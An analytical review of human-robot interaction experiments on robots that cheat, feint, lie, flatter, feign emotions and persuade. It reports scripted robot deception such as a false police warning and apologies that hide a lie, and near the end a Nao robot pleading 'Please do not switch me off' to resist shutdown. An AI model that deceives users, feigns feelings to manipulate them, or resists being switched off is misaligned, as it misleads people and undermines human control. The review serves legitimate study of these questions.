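A referee can cheat more discreetly than a player. In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, Vázquez, May and colleagues (2011) built a robot referee that announced the winner of each round. They wanted it to secretly even out the wins, hoping people would play longer and with more interest.

*Methods for Studying Group Interactions in HRI* (Vázquez, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called ShakeTime!. Four players sat round a turntable that held vibrating plastic fruit and a corkscrew with a vaguely human shape, which acted as referee. The first player to press a button when a particular fruit vibrated was supposed to win. The winner ate grapes, while the others had to eat carrots. If several players pressed at nearly the same time, the robot gave the round to whichever of them had lost most often. Players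 could hardly dispute the result, because they assumed a machine could measure small differences in time better than they could.

Even when the robot altered results noticeably, players who were more suspicious also tended to feel that it was malfunctioning. This resembles the reaction to Nico's false announcements. When the researchers revealed the trick, some players approved of it, but others lost interest in the game, mostly because they thought it was unfair. So a trick that keeps people playing may put some of them off once they find out about it. The players also accepted lying by this robot more readily than lying by robots in general.

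Players may also trust a machine's moves more when they can see them. Biswas and Murray (2025), in *Robots Playing Fair?*, had 71 people play rock-paper-scissors with a Pepper robot and with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Players trusted Pepper significantly more, and winning or losing did not significantly affect their trust. Biswas and Murray attribute the higher trust to Pepper's visible actions, which gave people a stronger sense that the game was fair. Pepper also has a face and a humanlike body, so visibility may not be the whole explanation. A visible hand would expose cheating by a robot that changed its move clumsily, as Nico did, but not by one that read the player's hand quickly enough to choose its own move a moment later.

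In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, Terada and Ito (2011) wanted players to notice that the robot had tricked them. They used Darumasan ga Koronda, a Japanese children's game similar to "red light, green light", in which one player chants with their back turned while the others creep closer, then spins round to catch anyone still moving. The robot at first seemed unintelligent and unable to chant or move quickly. Then it suddenly sped up, and people felt deceived. In Danaher's terms this is hidden state deception, because the robot concealed an ability it had. Terada and Ito regard feeling deceived as a strong sign that someone is treating the robot as having intentions. But people can also say they feel cheated when a sunny morning turns to rain, so the feeling is better evidence if they can say what they think the robot was trying to do.

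### Misleading movements

A footballer who leans left before kicking to the right has not lied or broken a rule. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) worked out how a robot can make a similar feint when it reaches for one of two bottles on a table. The robot needs a model of how an onlooker guesses its goal. They assume that people expect efficient movement, so the more the robot's path would be a detour on the way to a goal, the less likely that goal seems.

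In their formula, the probability that the onlooker assigns to a goal is proportional to

exp(−(cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to the goal)) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from the start to the goal).

Cost here is a measure of effort based on the speed of the movement. Suppose reaching either bottle directly would take 4 units of effort. The robot's hand has already used 3 units and is now at a point from which the left bottle would take 2 more and the right bottle 4 more. The left bottle scores exp(−(3 + 2 − 4)), or about 0.37, and the right bottle scores exp(−(3 + 4 − 4)), or about 0.05. Dividing each score by their sum gives the left bottle a probability of 88% and the right bottle 12%, so if the robot is actually reaching for the right bottle, it is deceiving the onlooker well.

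The robot can use this model to plan three kinds of path. An exaggerated path keeps the probability of the decoy goal as high as possible, so the hand bulges towards the decoy before it swings back. A switching path points to the decoy, then to the real goal, and keeps alternating. An ambiguous path keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible until the end.

Six people without training in animation had already drawn deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, and they chose exaggeration about two-thirds of the time. Under the model, this is a good choice because an exaggerated path leaves the onlooker confident in the wrong answer instead of merely unsure. In an online test with 313 people, exaggerated paths deceived the most viewers, followed by ambiguous and then switching paths. Some viewers of the ambiguous path were very sure the dot was heading for one goal, although it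 was moving straight down the middle.

Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play against a real robot arm. Players had to guess which bottle it would take and grab that bottle first. The arm moved directly to its target in two practice rounds and misled them in the next. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. Players rated the robot as a better opponent after the trick but trusted it less. One player who thought the trick was deliberate trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. With so few players, this split is only a rough guide, but it shows that a feint can mislead people without making them think the robot meant to do so.

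Players can also learn to see through a feint. If a robot always points to the wrong one of two goals, people need only choose the other. Dragan and colleagues calculated that a robot's best long-term plan is to mislead at random half the time, so that people have no pattern to learn. They tested this on 51 people, who watched a dot move on a screen over six rounds. In each round, participants guessed the dot's goal when it was halfway along its path, then saw where it went.

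The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round the exaggerated path had lost much of its effect, and the ambiguous path did significantly better. The most successful dot over all six rounds misled people in rounds one, two, four and six and moved honestly in rounds three and five. The honest rounds kept the later deceptions effective, and people still tended to believe the dot in the last round.

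### A robot that teases

Turkish ice cream sellers are known for offering customers a cone on a long rod, then pulling it away as they reach for it. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, reproduced the routine with an industrial robot arm. The arm held a 55 cm rod with an imitation cone attached to the end by a magnet. A sensor tracked the person's hand so that the robot could dodge it, for example by twisting the cone to the far side of the rod or swinging it away in a large arc.

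The researchers recruited 91 people but lost one person's data to an equipment failure, so they analysed the results for 90. They told participants that the study was about a robot handing over an object and didn't mention tricks. Each participant had one plain handover and one with tricks, in random order, and afterwards rated each.

People found the handover with tricks more pleasurable, challenging and engaging, and thought the robot slightly more competent. But they also rated the robot as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe and less competent themselves. Kim and colleagues measured these effects by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the type of handover accounts for once other factors are set aside, and they treat 0.14 as large. The figure was 0.45 for pleasure and 0.50 for perceived safety, but only 0.06 for the robot's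 competence.

Some groups saw tricks that lasted two or four times as long as the shortest routine, but the length made no significant difference to people's ratings. The group with the longest routine said they would pay an average of $9.87 for an ice cream served with tricks and $4.59 for one without. This is weak evidence that teasing is good for business, because the other groups showed no significant difference between the two prices. The groups' average prices for the plain handover also ranged from $4.51 to $8.06, although the handover was the same for everyone.

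Kim and colleagues think the deception itself made people feel less safe, since those who managed to take the cone during the tricks felt no safer than those who didn't. But the tricks also involved a rod swinging quickly near people's hands, unlike the plain handover, and this could also explain why people felt less safe. Testing an equally lively routine that the robot announced in advance would show how much of the loss in trust and perceived safety was due to the deception.

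### What players notice, and why games say little about harm

Games are good for finding out when people recognise deception, and the results suggest that people often assume a machine's deception is unintentional. Players took Nico's false announcements for a fault, suspicious players thought the referee was malfunctioning, and some people misled by the robot arm attributed the trick to how its joints worked. People most readily saw an intention when the act left them worse off and was hard to explain as a breakdown. A deceptive robot could therefore escape blame by looking faulty, although its users might lose confidence in it for the same reason.

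It is much harder to learn from games how harmful deception is. *Deception and rationality in robogames* notes that deceptive behaviour is part of this kind of play and that players expect it. A feint that improves a robot opponent could be frightening in a medical robot. The stakes in ShakeTime! were also low, since players risked only having to eat a carrot. Vázquez and colleagues doubt that people would accept deception as readily in other circumstances.

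Players also tend to learn the truth quickly. The people who learned to distrust the exaggerated path saw the dot's real goal at the end of every round. A patient whose robot lies about their health may not find out for years, if ever, and so has no chance to adapt. In their review, Esposito and colleagues found that robot deception had effects ranging from loss of trust, which also follows spoken lies, to better engagement and performance. The benefits seen in games cannot be assumed to carry over to settings where people have not agreed to play.

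*Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) describes an experiment closer to a real swindle, in which 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. They played with two robots that looked like desk lamps. The "Dealer" appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant, and the "Advisor" pressed a button to recommend a card. For one group, the Advisor gave good advice in all ten rounds. For the other, it was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, so participants lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the bobbing movement they used to celebrate a win.

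This single false tip gave participants a worse opinion of the Advisor and of robots in general, at least temporarily, even though the two robots could not speak and did not look human. But these participants also lost their coins, and disappointment alone might have worsened their opinion. To tell how much of the change was due to the apparent swindle, researchers would need a group that lost the same coins through bad luck.

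## Experiments and surveys on robots that lie

The lamp-shaped Advisor misled its players by pressing a button. A robot that talks can also invent a danger, blame someone else for its own mistake or claim to be pleased, and it can apologise when it is found out. Rogers (2024) argues in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You* that people often benefit from lying, so a robot that learns its social skills from them may learn to lie too. In the experiments so far, researchers have written the lies themselves, then measured whether people act on them and how much they still trust the robot once they find out.

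### A false warning about police

In 2023, Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard asked people in a driving simulation to rush a friend to hospital with a robot assistant on board. The robot falsely warned that police were ahead. Esposito and colleagues report that the warning persuaded 45% of the 20 in-person participants and 31% of the 341 online participants to keep to the speed limit. Those persuaded in person explained that the robot seemed to know more about the situation than they did.

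In an earlier study without a robot, about 11% of drivers kept to the speed limit. Esposito and colleagues describe the 11% as people who broke the limit, as though the robot had urged drivers to speed, but a warning about police is a reason to slow down. The lie therefore seems to have made careful driving about three or four times as common. This estimate is rough because the participants in the two studies may have differed in other ways.

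The gap between 45% and 31% is weak evidence that a lie works better face to face. The 45% is only nine people out of 20, and if the true share were 31%, a group of 20 would still include nine or more careful drivers about one time in seven. The groups also differed in age and sex. Participants in the laboratory were mostly women and had an average age of 19, while those online were mostly men and had an average age of 36.

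Participants did not know during the drive that the warning was false, and a true one would presumably have slowed them just as much. The effects specific to a lie begin when people discover it. After the drive, participants learned that there had been no police, and the robot gave one of five responses. In one, it did not apologise. In another, it said it was sorry but did not admit to deceiving anyone. In the other three, it admitted the deception and added a simple apology, an emotional apology or an explanation of why it had lied.

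Trust fell after every response. Online, the size of the fall depended on what the robot said, and the apology without an admission had a significantly different effect from the rest. According to the text of the review by Esposito and colleagues, this apology left trust lower than the other responses did, but Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, announced that it repaired trust better. A table in the review may explain the conflict. It describes the *change* in trust as significantly lower in this group, which can mean that people lost less trust, so the university's version is more likely to be right.

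A driver who hears only "I'm sorry" can suppose that a sensor misread something or that the police had moved on, but an admission that the robot lied rules out both explanations. Players of rock-paper-scissors likewise took the robot Nico's false announcements for a fault. Drivers who heard no apology could also imagine a fault, but the robot expressed no regret to them.

If this explanation is correct, the apology that best protects trust works by hiding the lie, which makes it a second deception. The emotional apology is also deceptive, because the robot expressed remorse it did not have. A company that chose its robot's apologies only by their effect on trust would have a reason to avoid the honest ones.

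### Blame, bad hints and a false tip

Luc Wijnen, Joost Coenen and Beata Grzyb (2017) had a robot deny its own mistake and blame the person working with it. They measured trust partly through a trust game, in which a player decides how many tokens to give a partner in the hope of getting more back. The 14 participants gave the lying robot significantly fewer tokens, according to Esposito and colleagues, and rated it as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible. The sample was very small, but the participants' opinions of the robot were consistent with their behaviour towards it.

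The lie made no significant difference to how intelligent or humanlike the robot seemed, but in Ullman's videos of Battleship, cheating made a Nao seem slightly more intelligent. It takes some ingenuity to move a ship without being told to, whereas a denial is easy to script, and the person blamed already knows it is false.

In a memory card game, Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi (2023) had a robot advise 37 people on which card to choose. When it gave wrong suggestions, people thought it less reliable and had less faith in its abilities. Wrong hints were also associated with less willingness to accept later ones. But a player can't tell a deliberately wrong hint from a mistake, and either is a good reason to stop listening. The result therefore shows that people discount a bad adviser, but it doesn't establish that they resented being deceived.

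Resentment is much clearer in the card-betting experiment by Heimann Saadon and colleagues, in which the Advisor's one false tip cost players their winnings. To avoid suggesting that the robots had colluded, the researchers asked open questions about the experience. Of the 24 players who had received the false tip, 18 brought up the robots' intentions. Sixteen thought the robots had worked together to deceive them, and two thought the Advisor had made a mistake. One player said it had "back-stabbed" her, and another called the whole thing a scam. Nobody in the group that received only good advice mentioned the robots' intentions.

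The interviews also suggest that people generalised from these two robots to others. Of the 20 players who had lost their coins and talked about robots in general, 15 were negative, compared with one of 22 in the other group. Some said they would be warier of the next robot they met. The two groups also differed clearly on questionnaires about attitudes to robots. There was only borderline evidence that players saw the robots as close allies, or the Advisor as cold.

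The wrong hint in the memory game and the wrong tip in the betting game were both bad advice, but the tip came with much stronger signs of a plan. The Advisor had been right nine times before it gave a wrong tip with everything at stake, and both robots then celebrated with a few seconds of movement. The celebration probably mattered, since a robot that had made a mistake would have no reason to celebrate, and one player complained that the two were celebrating her loss together. Repeating the experiment with a false tip and no celebration would show how much the celebration contributed to the sense of betrayal.

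Heimann Saadon and colleagues were surprised that players rated the Advisor as less competent, given earlier evidence that cheating makes robots seem clever. They suggest that anger outweighed any admiration. A simpler possibility is that an adviser that gives wrong advice in the most important round seems bad at advising, whatever its motives.

### Flattery and feigned feelings

Some lies are meant to help the person being deceived. Shim and Arkin (2016) gave 34 people, with an average age of 69, a task that combined movement with mental work. In the deceptive version, a robot made a gesture of happy surprise even after someone had given more than two wrong answers. The gesture falsely implied that the person had done well and that the robot was pleased. Esposito and colleagues report that flattered participants performed no better than those who got truthful feedback, but found the task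 less taxing.

Participants also had trouble saying whether such deception was acceptable. They struggled with broad statements, for instance that a robot should always be honest. They were slightly more willing to accept deception for people's benefit when the statement named a setting, such as medicine, education or a rescue.

Feigned feelings can affect behaviour as well as comfort. Katie Winkle and colleagues (2021) used a robot to encourage exercise in two studies, with 92 and 121 participants. One version told people it was pleased and excited to meet and work with them. Another claimed to share their preferences, such as exercising alone or in company. A third made no social conversation. People did significantly more voluntary repetitions with the first two versions than with the third. They most often chose the excited robot as the most motivating and the one they would like to work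 with, although a good number preferred the one that claimed to share their preferences.

Few of these participants felt wronged. Most thought the robot was either not deceptive or deceptive but acceptable. When people compared several versions, the vast majority said none was deceptive, often because the robot was only a machine. They may have meant that a machine can't intend to deceive, or that nobody would be taken in by one. If they meant the second, people worked harder for a robot whose excitement they didn't believe in, which is close to what Sætra calls partial deception.

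However, the extra repetitions don't prove that the false claims caused people to exercise more. The neutral robot was less sociable as well as less deceptive, and friendly conversation may be enough to keep someone exercising. Testing a robot that greeted people warmly and praised their effort without claiming any feelings would have separated the two explanations. If that robot motivated people equally well, designers would lose their main justification for the false claims.

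Participants were more confident that the robot was deceptive when it claimed shared tastes than when it claimed to be excited. This may be because a robot plainly doesn't go to the gym, while people have no agreed test for whether a machine can be excited.

Anouk van Maris and colleagues (2020, 2021) studied whether displays of emotion lead older people to become attached to a robot. Some participants, who were aged up to 90, met a Pepper robot that varied its pitch, speed of speech, posture and gestures to seem emotional. According to Esposito and colleagues, this made the robot seem more socially present but did not significantly change attachment scores. Yet when asked directly whether they had feelings for the robot, people who had met the emotional version agreed more strongly. The displays caused no measurable distress.

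The two reports describe 14 people, mostly men, and may well describe the same group. An experiment this small could easily miss an effect on attachment, and the average may be the wrong thing to examine. Most participants showed little attachment, but for a few it started high and stayed high. The Sharkeys worry about people like these few, and the others' indifference would not make it safe for them to confide in a machine. Most participants said they would miss the robot, including those who were only slightly attached to it.

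A robot can also misrepresent its feelings to get something. Byeong June Moon, JongSuk Choi and Sonya Kwak (2021) had a robot tell people either "I am okay" or "I am not okay" in a cheerful or a sad voice, sometimes with the voice contradicting the words, and measured donations for the robot. Among the 48 participants, words that aroused empathy increased donations, but a sad voice reduced them, and apparent malfunctions reduced them slightly. An appeal for sympathy can therefore make money for a robot's owner.

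### Mistakes that feel like betrayal

People also lose trust in a robot that makes honest mistakes, and they react to some of these mistakes much as they do to a lie. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they published in *Science Robotics*, in which fifty men talked and made joint decisions with a Pepper robot. Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact with some of the men, and stayed still with the others.

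George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* adds that each man spent about two and a half hours with the robot. The conversations, on subjects such as travel and music, went smoothly at first. Later, Pepper interrupted, rambled off topic and argued illogically. The researchers recorded brain activity with a sensor on the forehead, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust and noted how often the men followed Pepper's advice.

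Errors damaged trust and made the men less likely to take advice, whether or not Pepper was expressive. George Mason University reports that the fall was faster and steeper with the expressive version, though people had found it more engaging. In their article, Ayaz and colleagues instead emphasize that expressiveness changed how the men's brains dealt with the errors.

When the expressive Pepper made a mistake, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain. One tracks uncertainty and broken expectations, and the other helps people work out other people's intentions. The two regions also became more closely coordinated, which did not happen with the motionless robot. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, and men with higher oxytocin trusted the expressive robot less and followed its advice less often. Oxytocin is best known for its role in bonding, so a rise during a disappointing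 conversation was unexpected. The researchers think it reflected suspicion.

The researchers conclude that lifelike behaviour makes people treat an error as bad manners instead of a technical fault. The argument is plausible, and could help explain why a pair of celebrating desk lamps seemed like swindlers. But the links between brain activity, oxytocin and trust are correlations, which don't establish that one caused the next. The participants were all young men, and the study used only one design of robot. The choice of errors may matter too. Interrupting is rude in a person but giving a wrong temperature isn't, so an expressive robot might lose no more trust than a plain one over a mistake that isn't rude.

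Because Pepper told no lies, this experiment can't show whether a lie does more damage than an error. Testing that would require a robot to do the same thing to everyone and then give different people different accounts of it. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) came close to this design with 82 people who played a competitive game against a robot. The robot broke a promise, presented the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity, and then either apologised or denied it. People were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot framed the breach as a failure of integrity and then denied it. A robot's account of a broken promise can therefore affect how people treat the robot, even when the breach is the same.

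### Repairing trust after errors and after lies

Most research on how robots can win back trust deals with errors, and its main recommendation is to apologise and explain. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this work and lists the combination among the most effective strategies, adding that detailed explanations are more useful than vague ones. Promises are riskier. In one experiment the paper describes, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing about its first failure.

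Even a good apology has a limited effect on trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust during construction-style tasks in which a robot failed on purpose and then apologised. The apology improved people's view of how the robot communicated more than their belief in its competence. The share of people willing to try again was 90% after one failure and 63% after two. In experiments reported in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a robot violated people's trust three times in a row. Afterwards, no apology, explanation, promise or denial had fully restored their view of its ability or integrity, and denials consistently did worst. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests caution about such results, because a robot that keeps failing may leave people no time to recover from one violation before the next.

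The advice to explain is harder to apply to a lie. People who learn that a robot took a wrong turn because of glare on its camera know when to rely on it. But if they learn that it made up the police to get them to slow down, they also learn that it will mislead them for what it treats as a good enough reason. Even if they agree with the reason, they may wonder what else it has made up, so an explanation that helps them understand the lie can also make them less likely to believe what the robot says later.

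The driving experiment would be consistent with the research on errors if the drivers took the robot's lie for a mistake. *When Robots Say No* cites evidence that an apology can help when people attribute a failure to incompetence. A robot that apologises without admitting that it lied encourages people to make that attribution, and so they treat it as leniently as they would a faulty machine. The advantage may not last. The drivers met the robot for only one journey, and anyone who later learned that the warning was a deliberate lie would have reason to distrust the robot for both the lie and the apology that concealed it.

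### What people think of robots that lie

For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues recruited 498 people online, aged 18 to 84, and had each read one of three short stories in which a robot deceives someone else. In the story about external state deception, a care robot lets an elderly woman believe that her dead husband is still alive. In the one about hidden state deception, a robot housekeeper in a rented holiday home records the guests without their knowledge. In the one about superficial state deception, a robot in a shop says that it is in pain while helping a colleague move something heavy.

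Readers rated how deceptive the robot was, from 0 to 100, and how far they approved of its behaviour, from −100 to +100.

| Story | Average deceptiveness | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| Secret recording | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| False expression of pain | 60.4 | −39.3 |

People distinguished between how deceptive an act was and how wrong it was. They considered the lie and the show of pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the show of pain. Which story people read accounted for 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% of the variation in perceived deceptiveness. Approval ratings for the lie had a standard deviation of 59 points, however, so a substantial number of readers must have disapproved of it.

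The researchers then asked how readers would justify what the robot had done. For the lie to Maria, 58% gave a recognisable reason, usually that it prevented harm or spared her feelings, and only ten people said nothing could justify it. For the secret recording, 24% gave a reason, such as security or checking the quality of the robot's work, while 58 people called it unjustifiable. For the pain, 27% gave a reason, nearly always that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues, and 38 people rejected any justification. These figures probably overstate how readily people excuse robots, because the question asked them for an excuse.

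Readers also said whether anyone besides the robot had behaved deceptively. In the recording story, 111 of the 161 readers named the owner or manager of the property. In the other two stories, more than three-quarters named nobody else. Most readers of the story with the lie therefore treated the robot as the only deceiver, which fits poorly with Sætra's view that a person must always answer for a robot's deception. But readers were asked only who had deceived, and someone can be responsible for a deception without having taken part in it. People also seem to name someone besides the robot when they can see who profits. A landlord gains from secret footage, but it isn't obvious who gains from Maria's false belief.

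The ratings are also harder to interpret because each type of deception appeared in only one story, so its effect can't be separated from that of the story's other details. The lie benefited the person deceived, while the recording served someone else, so readers may have been judging whose interests the robot served rather than what kind of falsehood it used. Two more stories would help settle this. In one, a robot would lie about someone's health to sell treatment. In the other, a robot would hide a fall detector from a patient who would be embarrassed by it. If people condemned the lie and excused the hidden detector, the beneficiary would matter more than the type of deception.

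Some readers may also have been rating something other than the deception. When the researchers asked which behaviour they had been judging, 64% of those who read about Maria identified the lie. In the other stories, 60% identified the recording and 72% the expression of pain.

Rosero's team had expected more people to be unsure about the robot that expressed pain, because scholars disagree about whether feigned feelings are deceptive. The share who answered "not sure" did not differ significantly between the stories, but 28% of those who read about the pain referred to the robot's programming or said that a robot can't deceive, so some laypeople raise the same points as scholars. In an earlier survey of 1,565 people, which Esposito and colleagues include in their review, Rosero found that people blamed a robot less if it justified its actions by claiming to have mental states, such as wanting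 something. If the robot has no such wants, its false claim led people to judge its actions less harshly.

### Where judgement and behaviour part

Readers of the shop story disapproved of a robot that pretended to be in pain, but people who exercised with a robot that pretended to be excited mostly didn't mind, and did more repetitions for it. It looks as if people object to this kind of pretence in principle even though it works on them. The different reactions could also come from the pretences themselves. A robot that fakes pain is asking for sympathy and perhaps for help with the lifting, whereas one that fakes excitement is only asking people to do the exercises they came to do.

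The contrast between Maria's robot and the robot in the car is easier to explain. Readers on average approved of a kind lie, while drivers lost trust in a robot that had lied to them, even when it explained its reasons. These reactions are compatible. A person can think that a doctor was right to lie to a frightened patient and still find the doctor's later reassurances harder to believe, because the doctor might lie again. The readers were also judging a lie told to somebody else, and did not have to rely on the robot afterwards.

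AIhub quotes Rosero describing written scenarios as an inexpensive way to get a baseline, which further experiments could confirm or dispute. The most useful experiment would present the same lie to two groups, one reading about it and the other hearing it from a robot, and ask both for the same ratings. Researchers could then tell whether the gap comes from the method or the lie.

There is hardly any evidence to compare on secret recording, the behaviour people condemned most strongly. None of the 16 experiments reviewed by Esposito and colleagues tested how people respond to a robot that secretly records them. Such an experiment would be difficult to run, because participants can't react to a recording they don't know about, and once they are told, the researchers have to justify having made it.

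## Experiments on persuasion by robots

A robot can persuade people without lying to them, by giving honest reasons, appealing to their sympathy or steadily encouraging them, provided they remain free to refuse. The robot that warned drivers about imaginary police was meant to slow them down, and a warning about real police would have had the same aim. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly by checking whether people change a choice after a robot speaks to them.

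### Choosing, listening and choosing again

In many of these experiments, a participant makes a choice, the robot argues for a different one, and the participant chooses again. The researchers then count how many participants switched to the robot's suggestion, or measure how far they moved towards it.

Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, describe an experiment that Aimi Ghazali and colleagues published in 2020. Participants chose which of three charities should receive a €1 donation. A SociBot, a robot that can display different faces, then tried to change their minds with a scripted message, and they could keep or revise their choice. Each participant did this five times. A hidden operator controlled the robot.

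This design records a decision instead of an opinion, and compares it with the same person's earlier decision. But people can change their choice without being persuaded. Someone who likes all three charities equally and picks at random each time will choose the one the robot recommends in about a third of the rounds, so the robot will seem to succeed in one or two rounds out of five even if the person ignores it. Researchers could measure this random switching with a control group that chose twice and heard no advice. Many instead compare two versions of a robot, such as one that gestures and one that stays still. Random switching should be equally common with both, so the comparison can show which version is more persuasive, but not how persuasive either one is.

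Participants can also change their minds easily in this task, because the euro goes to charity either way. A robot that can persuade people to give a euro to a different charity may have no effect on someone who has supported the same charity for twenty years.

### Which features make a robot persuasive

*A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022) covers 60 studies from 54 papers published between 2005 and 2019. It sorts the features researchers tested into five groups.

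| Group | What researchers varied | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Whether the advice came from a robot, a screen, a leaflet or a person | Robots generally did better than leaflets, phones and non-social robots, with mixed results against virtual characters and people |
| Interaction | Speech, gaze, gestures | Robots with more of these cues were generally more persuasive, though gestures had only marginal effects |
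| Context | Difficulty of the task, company, culture | Generally made a difference |
| Social character | Gender, trustworthiness, humanlike personality | Mixed |
| Persuasive strategy | Returning favours, making a small request before a large one, threats | Mixed, though more than half had at least a marginal effect |

Liu and colleagues describe the results for modality, interaction and context as consistent, but this refers to their direction, not their size. The modality result is also less impressive than it sounds, since a talking robot is much more noticeable than a leaflet and may persuade more people simply because more of them pay attention. Comparing a robot with a virtual character that talks and moves is a better test of whether the physical body matters, and the results of those comparisons were mixed. Pooled estimates of the body's effect appear later, with the evidence on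 reliability.

*Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on interaction. A robot advised 32 people in one of four ways: with a flat voice and a still body, with an expressive voice, with bodily cues such as gaze and gesture, or with both vocal and bodily cues. People followed its suggestions significantly more often when it used these cues than when it used none, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones. This seems to conflict with the marginal effect of gestures in the review, but the robot combined gestures with other movements, and the gestures may have contributed little by themselves. Two papers by Jaap Ham and colleagues on a storytelling robot do not settle the question, since according to the review, gaze and gesture strengthened each other's effect in only one of them.

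In the studies of context, people took more of the robot's advice when the task was harder. This may not be a social response. People who don't know an answer have good reason to consult any source that might help, and they would probably also use a calculator more often for harder sums.

Results on social character conflict partly because researchers use one word for different things. To make a robot seem credible, one team gave it practical knowledge, another had it cite an expert, another gave it a title, and another changed its face. Two such experiments can have conflicting results that are both correct. Liu and colleagues recommend first checking whether people notice the intended quality. One team did this by testing eight ways for a robot to be polite before measuring whether politeness was persuasive.

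The settings were also narrow. About 64% of the research used artificial tasks, such as planning for survival on Mars or copying out formulas, and 87% of the studies took place in a laboratory. Laboratory sessions typically lasted between half an hour and two hours. Only two field studies followed people for longer, one for six weeks and the other for six months.

### Gender, appeals and encouragement

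Experiments on robot gender have had mixed results. Mikey Siegel, Cynthia Breazeal and Michael Norton (2009) had a humanoid robot with either a male or a female voice ask visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston for a donation. Men were more likely to donate to the female robot, while women showed little preference. Visitors also tended to find a robot of the opposite sex more credible, trustworthy and engaging. Liu and colleagues report that no other experiment on gender fully supported this finding.

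In the museum experiment, women also responded differently when they had someone with them. This is a reason to be cautious about using donations to measure persuasion, because a visitor who gives money in front of a friend may care more about seeming generous than about anything the robot said.

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat (2019) tested ten kinds of appeal on 200 participants, who had to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. The appeals included threats, criticism, flattery, claims of authority, logic and emotion. In the emotional appeal, the robot said it would be happy if the person used its guess. Emotional and logical appeals were the most persuasive.

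These two appeals probably work for different reasons. A logical appeal gives people grounds to think that the robot's guess is accurate. The robot's happiness has no bearing on how many beans are in the jar, so anyone who adopts its guess to make it happy is doing it a favour. That is easy to do when the guess doesn't matter much, but the same appeal might not persuade a patient to accept a diagnosis. Also, 200 people is not a large sample for comparing ten appeals, and the ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

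Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of encouragement without any factual argument. They had 180 students inflate balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned a little money, but the student lost the money for that balloon if it burst. Some students played alone, some next to a silent Pepper robot, and some next to a Pepper that urged them to keep pumping. The encouraged students took significantly more risks than either other group, while the silent robot made no significant difference.

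The silent robot rules out the possibility that students took risks merely because a robot was in the room. But the encouragement may not have had to come from a robot, because no group heard the same words from a loudspeaker or read them on the screen. It is also unclear whether the influence was harmful. The encouraged students burst more balloons but earned more money overall, so the other students had been too cautious and the robot's advice was good. The same encouragement would be bad advice at a slot machine, where it might be just as effective.

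### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested a plea that a robot made on its own behalf. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students. Each participant had spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted with some participants, saying it was looking forward to its birthday and joking about a pizza as big as itself, but kept strictly to the task with others.

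At the end of the session, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot then cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although most people who heard the plea still switched the robot off.

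The robot's style of conversation made no significant difference to whether people switched it off, though Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to be harder to switch off. The style did affect how long people hesitated. The table gives the average time in seconds before those who switched the robot off first tried to.

| Earlier conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
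|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Strictly about the task | 14.4 | 4.3 |

People hesitated longest to switch the robot off after the least friendly conversation. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the robot's emotional outburst conflicted with people's impression of it as purely functional, and that they needed time to make sense of it. If so, the hesitation reflects confusion more than sympathy. The average hesitation was 14.4 seconds, but the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds, so a few very slow people may account for much of the average. The times also exclude people who never tried to switch the robot off, who may have been the most reluctant.

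Some people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they were curious whether it would go on talking, were surprised, or worried about doing something wrong. The last reason matters because a warning not to press a button can be useful information about a machine. A robot that objected calmly that it was still saving data might have stayed on just as often. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the robot's claim to be afraid, which in Danaher's terms is superficial state deception.

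The experimenter's announcement may have influenced people too. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants rated it 2.9 on average, so many took it at least partly as a request. Some who ignored the robot's plea may therefore have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. People liked the chatty robot better, and those who liked the robot more reported more stress after being asked to switch it off.

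### Resistance and suspicion

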